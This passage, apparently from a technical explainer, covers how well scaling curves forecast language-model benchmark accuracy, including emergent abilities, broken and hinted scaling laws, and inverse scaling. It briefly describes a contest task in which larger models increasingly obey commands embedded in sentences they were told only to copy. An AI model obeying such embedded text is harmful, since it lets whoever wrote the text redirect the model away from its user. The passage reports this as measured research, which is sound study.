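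For that harder task, Patel, Reddy and colleagues used saved versions of a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and forecast accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training.

| Input to the curve | HellaSwag error | Average error, ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps (direct sigmoid, as in Owen) | 10.5 points | 5.5 points |
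| Loss on web text (exponential, as in Gadre and colleagues) | 9.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Proxy metric (power law) | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |

On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early data with an R² above 0.9, but the loss-based curve then overshot. The direct sigmoid missed by even more there, though it gave the best forecasts for BoolQ and OpenBookQA. On average, it made little difference here whether accuracy was predicted directly or through a general loss. Using information about the particular benchmark made more difference.

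The proxy forecasts had an advantage over the others because Patel, Reddy and colleagues could choose the most predictable of 80 metrics for each benchmark. They chose using only early training data, which guards against selecting a metric after seeing which one forecast best. But all ten forecasts extend a single training run, so the experiment did not test whether the same curves hold across model sizes, which a developer planning a model ten times the size would need to know.

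## Why do some tasks stay at chance and then improve abruptly, and can the rise be foreseen?

Some rises look abrupt because the benchmark gives no credit until an answer is completely right, even though the model has been improving steadily. Other rises remain abrupt when researchers switch to a more gradual measure, and on some tasks, models that differ only in their random starting points either succeed or fail. A curve fitted only to scores from well before a sharp rise can't predict when the rise will come. Forecasters have done better by giving small models hints, which help the models solve enough problems for their scores to begin to show a trend.

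Researchers often call an ability that appears this abruptly "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests count an answer as correct only if every token is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, showed how this can turn steady progress into a jump. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes at different tokens are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability p^n. For ten-token answers:

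| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

From each row to the next, accuracy per token rises by 15 points and the number of wrong tokens per answer falls by 1.5. The share of fully correct answers hardly changes at first, then jumps from 11% to 60%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on 100 questions about nine times out of ten.

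Suppose that the loss per token falls with model size as A/N^α. The probability of getting a token right is then e^(−A/N^α), so for an answer of n tokens

−ln(accuracy) = n·A/N^α

This has the same form as the two-constant law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly to accuracy, except that it uses model size instead of compute. If all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jumps, they would be about as easy to forecast as the loss, provided the test had enough questions to measure very low accuracies.

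Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the explanation by asking four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts how many tokens are wrong, and performance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above zero, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^n predicts.

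"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the reports of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench used one of two all-or-nothing rules: exact match, or whether the model's most probable option was the correct one. For LaMDA, a Google language model, jumps under the second rule disappeared when the paper used the Brier score instead. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better.

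The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks were scored only by those two rules. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that the benchmark often scores a task in several ways, and that the other measures rarely show a jump. However, their screening method can miss a jump. It divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence, although the last step is 70 points. The survey also reports that some tasks still jump after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

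A gradual metric also doesn't remove the jump that users experience, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A forecaster still has to convert the gradual metric into accuracy.

### Competition between the listed answers

On a multiple-choice question, a model's score changes from 0 to 1 at the moment when the correct option overtakes the most probable wrong one. In this invented example with two options, the probability of the correct answer doubles with each model:

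| Model | Probability of correct answer | Probability of wrong answer | Correct answer's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 1% | 2% | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 29% | 0 |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 40% | 0 |
| 4 (largest) | 8% | 5% | 62% | 1 |

The loss on the correct answer falls by the same amount each time, about 0.69 nats, which doesn't show when the score will change.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) calculated how strongly the score on each question correlates with training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options.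 Converting the result to right or wrong reduced the correlations again.

In their example, a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, at 0.2 each, but wrong if it is all on one of them. In their data, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude between cases with the same probability for the correct one.

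The Brier score did little to restore the correlations, because it too depends on the wrong options. This limits the advice to use continuous metrics, since they can smooth a jump without making the result easy to forecast. Averaging over questions doesn't solve the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer, so the fluctuations don't simply cancel.

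Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that correct and incorrect options usually both become more probable as compute grows. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each incorrect option of every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate well.

Competition between answer options explains unreliable multiple-choice forecasts better than it explains abrupt rises in accuracy across a whole benchmark. Accuracy rises abruptly only if models start to rank the correct option first on many questions at about the same scale; otherwise, the rise is gradual.

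### A threshold in the loss

Answers to many questions might change from wrong to right together if they all depend on something that models learn at about the same loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a pattern of this kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested versions saved throughout training on twelve benchmarks.

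On eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The threshold was about the same for multiple-choice exams and for mathematics problems requiring written answers.

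All-or-nothing scoring does not fully account for the abrupt rise. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also plotted a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer, which began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but they warn that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, though both are guessing. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check with continuous measures for GSM8K, where a solution has many steps and all-or-nothing scoring could matter most.

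The lettered answer format could explain part of the MMLU result, since small models often can't use it. But RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that RACE improved earlier because it is easier. It provides the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires knowledge of many subjects. They don't explain why four such different tests should share a threshold.

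Researchers can find such a threshold only from models that have already crossed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. All scored close to chance on the same four benchmarks, so nobody could have found the value of 2.2 from them. That value also applies only to this training text and tokenizer, so another developer can't simply reuse it.

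### Training runs that succeed or fail

A scaling curve usually has one training run at each model size, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed, which determines the initial parameters, among other things. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their seed.

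At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that scored close to zero. As the models grew, the share of successful copies and the average accuracy rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures.

Suppose successful training runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises by 17 points per step, from 13.5% to 81.5%. A developer who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5% or 90%. The size at which the score jumps depends partly on chance, and the score may fall again before it settles at 90%.

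To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues also averaged the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer over the test. As with exact match, one bad token is enough to give an answer a poor score, but this measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The runs still formed two groups, so the explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* can't be complete for this task.

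Part of the change really was abrupt. No copy succeeded below a minimum size, and a group of highly successful copies appeared as soon as the models had three layers (in the experiments that varied depth) or two attention heads per layer (in those that varied width). Most copies did not succeed until the models were larger than that. A researcher who trained only one copy at each size would therefore probably overestimate the size needed to learn the task.

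Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train a large language model from scratch dozens of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, one group of the smaller models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. All the larger models scored about chance or better. The smaller models also split into separate groups by their loss on MMLU, but not by their ordinary training loss.

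This shows that whether a model learns a multiple-choice format can depend on luck. It is weaker evidence that luck affects knowledge or reasoning, and resetting two layers may not produce the same variation as training from scratch. Du and colleagues saw no such split among their three models, which began to improve at about the same loss, but three runs are too few to rule one out.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including word length and measures of vocabulary, jump together. This supports the view that a continuous measure can change abruptly. It doesn't show that benchmark accuracy jumps for the same reason, because these measures aren't task scores.

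When runs split into successes and failures, a forecaster has to predict both the chance of success and the score of a successful run. Estimating that chance takes many runs at each size. Even with an accurate forecast, a developer who trains the final model only once could still get a failed run, although this risk is small at sizes where nearly every run succeeds.

### How close to a sharp break must the data come?

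Caballero and colleagues tested whether a broken neural scaling law (BNSL), which joins power-law segments at smooth breaks, can forecast an abrupt rise. They trained a single-block transformer to add four-digit numbers, using 144 to 1,008 training examples, and trained more than 1,000 copies at each dataset size to average out luck. Performance improves slowly up to a sharp break at around 415 examples, then much faster.

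The BNSL predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the number at which the break occurs. By then the rise was well under way. The largest runs had 1,008 examples, so the successful forecast extended no further than 1.4 times the largest number used in the fit.

They then replaced the measurements with exact values from the fitted curve, as if they had trained infinitely many copies. Even without noise, an accurate forecast needed points up to at least 415 examples, almost at the break.

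The formula shows why earlier points are of so little use. Suppose the slope becomes steeper by 3 at the break. The table shows how far the error, after subtracting its limit, has fallen below a straight continuation of the first segment, for a sharp break (width f = 0.1) and a gentle one (f = 0.5).

| Scale relative to the break | Sharp break | Gentle break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | less than 0.001% | 9% |
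| 0.5 | 0.03% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 91% |

At half the scale of the break, the gentle bend is already easy to see, but the sharp one has changed the error by only 0.03%, far less than the sampling error of any ordinary benchmark. Enough exact values would in principle determine the constants, because the break slightly affects every point, but a fitting program can't recover the break from such tiny differences.

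Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions:

- When a break is sharp enough, the fitted points have to come close to it for a perfect forecast, however many training runs each point averages.
- When another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, no existing method can extrapolate past it.
- When the fitted points extend well beyond a sharp break, the points before it often don't improve the forecast.

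The second conclusion is the most worrying for a forecaster, because the fitted data contains no sign of a coming break. A curve can match every existing model and correctly predict the next two, yet miss a break just beyond them. The conclusion dates from 2022 and concerns forecasts made from the curve alone, so it doesn't rule out methods that use other information.

In 2026, Caballero and colleagues reached a matching result on a task called sparse parity, using the Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL), their extension of the BNSL to several inputs. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the label depends on whether four particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network isn't told which four, and there are 91,390 possible sets. Knowing three of them doesn't help, because the label still depends on the fourth.

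Neither the error nor the loss improves noticeably during the first few hundred training steps because there is no partial progress to reward, so a more gradual scoring rule doesn't solve the problem here. The UNSL still extrapolated the results accurately from points that each averaged more than 100 runs. But a simulation without noise showed the same limit as before, that a forecast can extend past a break only if the fitted points come close enough to it.

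When a break depends on several inputs, "close" means the shortest distance to it in any direction. If it depends on both model size and training time, for example, a small model trained for longer may reach it more cheaply than a large one. A forecaster who can't afford larger models may therefore approach the break by changing another input, such as the test's difficulty.

### Looking for a signal below the threshold

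Two small models that never solve a problem may still differ in how close they are to solving it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* describes several earlier ways to detect this difference. Hu and colleagues (2024) let a model keep trying until it succeeds, which measures very low success rates but takes about 10,000 attempts per problem if the rate is 1 in 10,000. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data from the task and fitted a law with the amount of data as a variable.

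Continuous measures such as task loss can also separate models that score at chance, but they don't always rank those models correctly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* used the loss on worked solutions to rank seven models that could solve almost none of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition for US school students. The rank correlation between this ranking and the models' true accuracies was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, the correlation was −0.05.

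The study's own approach is to make the benchmark easier by an adjustable amount, H, which it calls the hint level. At H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged. There are three kinds of hint:

- In truncation, the prompt contains the first part of a correct solution, and H is the fraction shown.
- In masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with some of its words hidden at random, and H is the fraction left visible.
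- In logit mixing, a stronger "teacher" model influences every token. A logit is a model's score for a possible next token before conversion into a probability, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the small model.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model couldn't simply copy it.

The most detailed tests used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. On the original GSM8K problems, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, which leaves almost nothing to extrapolate from. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of the solution shown and the compute, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

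### The law with hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* fits one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

accuracy = max( F, B + (A − B)·σ(β1·log10 C + β2·H + β3) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the standard sigmoid, C is training compute, and the other six symbols are fitted constants. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach and B is the sigmoid's lower end. F is a floor that keeps the prediction flat until the sigmoid rises above it.

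The sigmoid's input adds a term for compute to a term for hints, so a hint has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. The next table uses invented constants: β1 = 2, β2 = 8, β3 = −47.1, A = 1, and zero for B and F.

| Compute (FLOPs) | No hint (H = 0) | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 25% |
| 10^20 | 0.08% | 4.3% | 71% |
| 10^21 | 0.6% | 25% | 95% |
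| 10^23 | 25% | 95% | 99.9% |

Raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. On a test with 256 problems, the first three models would solve at most one or two without hints, so those scores would be little help in fitting a curve. Their hinted scores are high enough to fit the formula's constants. Setting H to zero in the fitted formula then gives a forecast of 25% for the largest model without hints.

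This doesn't contradict the limit Caballero and colleagues found. The hint level acts as a second input, and with hints the rise begins in models small enough to train with little compute. The fitted points are therefore close to the rise in terms of hint level, even though they are far from it in terms of compute.

### How accurate the hinted forecasts are

To test the law, the researchers fitted it to the smallest models in a family and predicted the unhinted accuracy of larger ones. They compared these predictions with those of a sigmoid fitted to the same small models' unhinted scores.

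| Forecast | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Median over all the model families and benchmarks | 4.3 points | 21 points |
| Delphi at 10^23 FLOPs on GSM8K, fitted up to 10^20 FLOPs | under 3 points | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on AIME, fitted to the two smallest models | 3.0 points | 88.2 points |

The Delphi forecast extends to a thousand times the compute of the largest fitted model, whose true accuracy was 25.9%. The ordinary sigmoid's forecast was still 12 points too low when fitted to models up to 10^22 FLOPs. For Qwen2.5, it predicted nearly 100%, but the true accuracy was 12%. The ordinary forecast can be much too high or much too low because unhinted scores near zero are compatible with almost any later rise.

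That also makes the ordinary sigmoid a weak baseline, so the errors of the hinted forecasts are more useful than the comparison. Over nine forecasts for Delphi, each fitted to a different number of small models, logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from fitting only models with up to 0.03% of the target's compute.

Those forecasts relied on training each of the smaller models three times. With a single run at each level of compute, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This fits the evidence from Zhao and colleagues that individual runs can be misleading. Repeating the runs also increases the compute the method needs.

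The kind of hint also affects the forecast. When the Delphi forecasts extended beyond ten times the fitted compute, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high. Across all the families, the average of the two beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 forecasts for the largest model. Part of the average's accuracy comes from errors that happen to cancel, and they may not cancel on another benchmark.

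Logit mixing avoids this problem on Delphi but needs a suitable teacher. The teacher for Delphi was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the solution. For the Qwen and Gemma families, which had already been post-trained, the teacher was a larger model from the same family, and the forecasts were poor. Some smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level. Smaller models made less confident predictions, so the teacher had more influence over them.

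The main results leave out combinations of model family and benchmark on which every model scored zero without hints. That is reasonable for measuring the size of an error, but it leaves little evidence about false alarms, where the law predicts a rise that doesn't happen. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether the next model will acquire a dangerous ability needs to know how often the law gives false alarms and how often it misses a real rise.

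Hints can also help only if part of a solution is useful on its own. A model that can finish a half-solved mathematics problem has probably learned some of the steps needed to solve the whole problem. In sparse parity, however, three of the four relevant bits give no information about the answer. The experiments included no task of that kind. The method also requires a correct worked solution for every problem, which will be harder to obtain for abilities that no person or model yet has.

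## Why does accuracy sometimes fall as scale grows?

A bigger model can do worse because it fits noise in its training data, or because it has trained on a small dataset too many times. It can also learn a pattern that helps it predict text but leads to wrong answers on a particular test. Some apparent reversals come from chance, or from comparing models that differ in more than size. Formulas M1 to M4 can't describe any of these curves, because each formula can only rise or only fall.

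### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues showed this in deep networks, including transformers trained to translate.

Training data contain noise, such as wrong labels. A small model can't fit all of this noise, so much of it averages out. A model at the error peak can match every training example, but only with one setting of its parameters. Matching the noise pushes those parameters to extreme values, which spoil the predictions on new examples. A much larger model can match the examples in many ways, and training tends to find a solution with smaller parameters.

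Linear regression shows the effect exactly. Suppose there are n training examples with p random inputs each, drawn from a normal distribution, and the noise in the labels has a variance of 1. If p is less than n − 1, the noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to the average squared error on new examples. If p is greater than n + 1, many solutions fit perfectly, and the one with the smallest coefficients adds n/(p − n − 1). With 100 training examples:

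| Number of inputs p | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

More data can also increase this error. For a model with 90 inputs, noise adds 1.3 to the error at 50 examples and 10 at 100, because the extra examples bring the peak close to the model's size. The total error may still fall, since more data also helps the model learn the real pattern.

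Caballero and colleagues fitted a broken neural scaling law (BNSL) with two breaks to Nakkiran and colleagues' translation results, using transformer width as the measure of scale. The loss falls until the first break, rises until the second, and then falls again. The curve also matched wider models left out of the fit. But the fitted points covered both breaks, so the forecast only extended the second descent and is no evidence that a BNSL can predict the peak. The result is also for loss, not accuracy.

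Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times and don't come close to fitting it exactly, so this kind of double descent is unlikely to explain falls in their benchmark scores.

### Too many passes through a small dataset

Accuracy can also fall when only the training time grows and the model and dataset stay the same. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pretrained on a 12-million-image subset of JFT, ImageNet accuracy fell with longer training.

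A network that processes 500 million images goes through that subset about 42 times, but through the full 300 million fewer than two times. In the early passes, a repeated picture still helps the network learn features that are useful for other pictures. Later, the network can keep lowering its training loss by memorising details of individual pictures. Those details don't help on ImageNet, and learning them can damage the useful features the network learned earlier.

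The turning point depends on the number of passes through the dataset as well as the total number of images processed. A curve plotted only against the total can't show why accuracy falls with one dataset but not another.

### Inverse scaling

In inverse scaling, a model gets worse at a task as it gets better at its training objective. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected examples through a public contest with cash prizes. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions along with results for GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win just because of a quirk of GPT-3. The models were trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs.

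Eleven of the 99 submissions won a prize. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the official answers on each winning task, so wrong labels do not explain the results. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example | Error that larger models make more often |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Complete a famous saying with a different last word | They give the usual ending |
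| The model imitates human mistakes | Decide whether "not P" follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | They reject the valid conclusion |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Choose what a beagle is not | They choose what a beagle is |
| The worked examples are misleading | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet paid off | They judge the bet by its result |

The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. In the logic task, the right answer to every question is "Yes", and most models scored close to either 100% or 0%. A small model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks without using any logic, so the fall may only show that larger models answer "No" more often. The task with famous sayings doesn't have this problem. Accuracy on it fell across almost the whole range of scales for most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.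 The causes are still hypotheses, since McKenzie and colleagues inferred them from the tasks and did not test them by changing the training data.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't always stop accuracy from falling with scale. One task asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake, and larger models tend to correct the mistake instead. Accuracy fell more steeply in some models that OpenAI and Anthropic had fine-tuned to be helpful than in models with only pretraining.

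In another task, the model has to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. The loss improved up to about 10^21 FLOPs, as models learned to copy, and then got worse as they began to follow the commands. McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling. A developer who tested only the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to resist such commands better.

The contest shows that inverse scaling can affect models from several developers. Because the entrants were looking for inverse scaling, the contest doesn't show how common it is. However, Lourie, Hu and Cho also found inverse curves among ordinary benchmark tasks.

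### Curves that turn upwards again

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the eleven winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell with scale on only four of the eleven tasks. PaLM's average accuracy over ten of the tasks first fell and then rose as the models grew.

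McKenzie and colleagues explain how accuracy can fall with scale when an easier task resembles the real one. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the easier task and confidently give its answer, which is wrong for the real task. Large enough models can do the real task. If a model guesses on 20% of two-option questions, does the easier task on 70% and does the real task on 10%, its expected accuracy is 20%, compared with 50% from guessing on every question. On the questions with "not", many model families scored close to chance up to about 10^22 FLOPs and below chance after that.

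Accuracy can turn upward without fully recovering. On the logic task and the questions with "not", the largest PaLM model scored higher than the next largest but still lower than the smallest. GPT-4 later got almost everything right on the logic task. These tests used models from 2022 and 2023, so we can't tell from them whether the four remaining curves have turned since.

A U-shape can also appear when accuracy on each group of questions moves in only one direction. For example, in an invented four-option test, half the questions are easy, and the other half are hard and have a tempting wrong option that models learn to choose early on.

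| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 25% | 25% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 15% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 35% | 8% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 55% | 5% | 30.0% |
| 5 (largest) | 80% | 4% | 42.0% |

As scale grows, accuracy only rises on the easy questions and only falls on the hard ones. The average first falls and then rises because the hard questions get worse before the easy ones improve much. The opposite order could have made the average rise and then fall. Judged by the average alone, the largest model seems to have overcome the problem, but it is the least accurate of the five on the hard questions.

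### Long answers from large language models

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for problems in ordinary benchmarks on which smaller models beat larger ones, testing 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from GSM8K, BoolQ, ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and the science part of MMLU. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. The average gap on these problems was 28.4 points.

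Hakim suspected that large models were writing too much and talking themselves into mistakes. To test this, the study gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Final answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

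With short answers, the large models overtook the small ones by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 points on MMLU science. The small models kept their lead on the other three benchmarks, and it grew slightly on BoolQ, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

Hakim concludes that large models can solve these problems but that ordinary prompts hide this ability. That may be partly right, but the results have other possible explanations. The first is selection, because the 115 problems were chosen for the large models' poor performance on them. Hakim reports 10 small and 11 large models, but the list of models has 19 small and 4 large, with all four large models from the Llama family. If each large model had an 80% chance of solving a problem and each small model had a 70% chance, with independent results, the small models would still lead by at least 5 points about 22% of the time. Luck could therefore produce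 a list of this length even if large models were better at every problem.

Selection also affects the test of short answers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the ordinary prompt mostly repeats the same mistakes. Any new wording can change those answers, so the large models' scores would tend to rise even if length made no difference. A reworded prompt that still allowed long answers would have separated the effect of new wording from the effect of length. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, since the gap on BoolQ did not shrink.

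Apart from length, the prompts differ in whether they ask for a letter. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the ordinary prompt doesn't, but the other two prompts do. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't find a letter, so a large model that explained the right answer in words without giving its letter could fail with the ordinary prompt and pass with the short one.

GSM8K doesn't have this problem because its answers are numbers, so its reversal is better evidence for Hakim's explanation. But the reversal involves only 13 problems, so one extra correct answer from any of the four large models raises their average by 1.9 points. A repeat on new problems, chosen without looking at these models' results, would be much more convincing.

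### Models that read images

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) did a similar search among vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions and compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question. They counted a reversal when the category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model got at least five more right than the larger one.

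This produced 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons. With so many comparisons, some will come from luck, so Saxena and colleagues also applied a statistical correction for the whole search:

| Result | Smaller model ahead | Larger model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by at least five questions | 375 | 5,000 |
| Still significant after correction | 16 | 2,478 |

The 16 are strong evidence that some reversals are real, but most of the others are too small to distinguish from noise. In 183 of the 375, the smaller model led by only five to seven questions. When Saxena and colleagues repeated six of the strongest comparisons on different hardware, with the same questions in the same order, the lead changed by up to 11 questions.

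Even when a larger model really does score lower than a smaller one, something other than size may be the cause. Models in the same family can differ in their training data and in the network that processes images. In 104 of the 375 cases, the two models used different types of image network. Some of the larger models were also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters but used only 3 billion per token, while the ordinary model that outscored it used all 8 billion of its parameters.

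To check how far these differences mattered, Saxena and colleagues kept only pairs in which the larger model used at least twice as many parameters per token, and 239 reversals remained in 8,214 comparisons. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in each of the three families with more than two sizes, they found 9 reversals in 666 comparisons. Most of the reversals in those families are therefore dips partway along the size range, not lasting declines. The fourth family, Molmo 2, has only two sizes, which produced 20 reversals in 222 comparisons. Training several sizes with the same data and design would show whether size alone can cause reversals.

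The strongest reversals also differ from one another. In one category, models must choose which of two ways a camera is moving, so guessing would score about 50%. In the repeated test, Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9%, no better than guessing, while its 32-billion-parameter model scored 24.1%, far below chance. The larger model may have been consistently answering a related question, such as which way the object appears to move. This resembles the middle stage in McKenzie and colleagues' explanation, after which a further increase in scale could raise accuracy again.

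The 4-billion-parameter model could solve a puzzle that asks for the missing piece of a picture, also with two options, scoring 80.7%, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.7%. Reversing the order of the options cut the smaller model's lead from 30 questions to 9, so part of the gap came from how the larger model handled the layout.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed all but 96 of the 375 reversals. Reversals persisted more often in categories that test perception than in university-level subjects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is the opposite of Hakim's remedy, yet both reduced the gap. Selection would make the gap shrink after any change of prompt, which is another reason to test such remedies on fresh questions.

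### Fitting a curve before the turn

The reversing curve from the discussion of the BNSL formula is y = 0.1 + 0.1·x^(−0.3)·(1 + x²)^0.25, where x is the scale relative to the break. Below the break, it is almost the same as the power law y = 0.1 + 0.1·x^(−0.3), which a forecaster would get by fitting M2 to accurate small-scale measurements.

| Scale relative to the break | True error | Power-law forecast |
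|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 24.7% | 24.4% |
| 1 | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 35.1% | 12.5% |

The power law fits the first three scores almost perfectly but misses by 11 points at ten times the scale of the break and by 23 points at a hundred times. A better fit to the early scores wouldn't help much. At a scale of 0.3, the two curves differ by about 0.3 points, and a benchmark would need roughly 150,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A BNSL could describe the turn, but the early scores contain almost no information about where it will come.

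Extrapolation can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Extending the falling curves from the contest to PaLM's scale would have predicted the wrong direction on several tasks.

Other measurements can give a warning before the overall score turns, and the useful ones depend on the cause:

- For double descent, the training error shows how close a model is to fitting its data exactly. The peak should come near the size at which that error reaches zero.
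- For overfitting, researchers can compare the loss on training images with the loss on new ones, and repeat the run with more distinct images. A widening gap suggests that the network has begun to memorise.
- For inverse scaling, they can track how often models choose each wrong option. Accuracy well below chance, or one wrong option that keeps gaining, suggests that models are learning an easier task.
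- For mixed benchmarks, separate curves for different groups of questions can reveal opposite trends that cancel in the average. Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the trends, or they will find some by luck.

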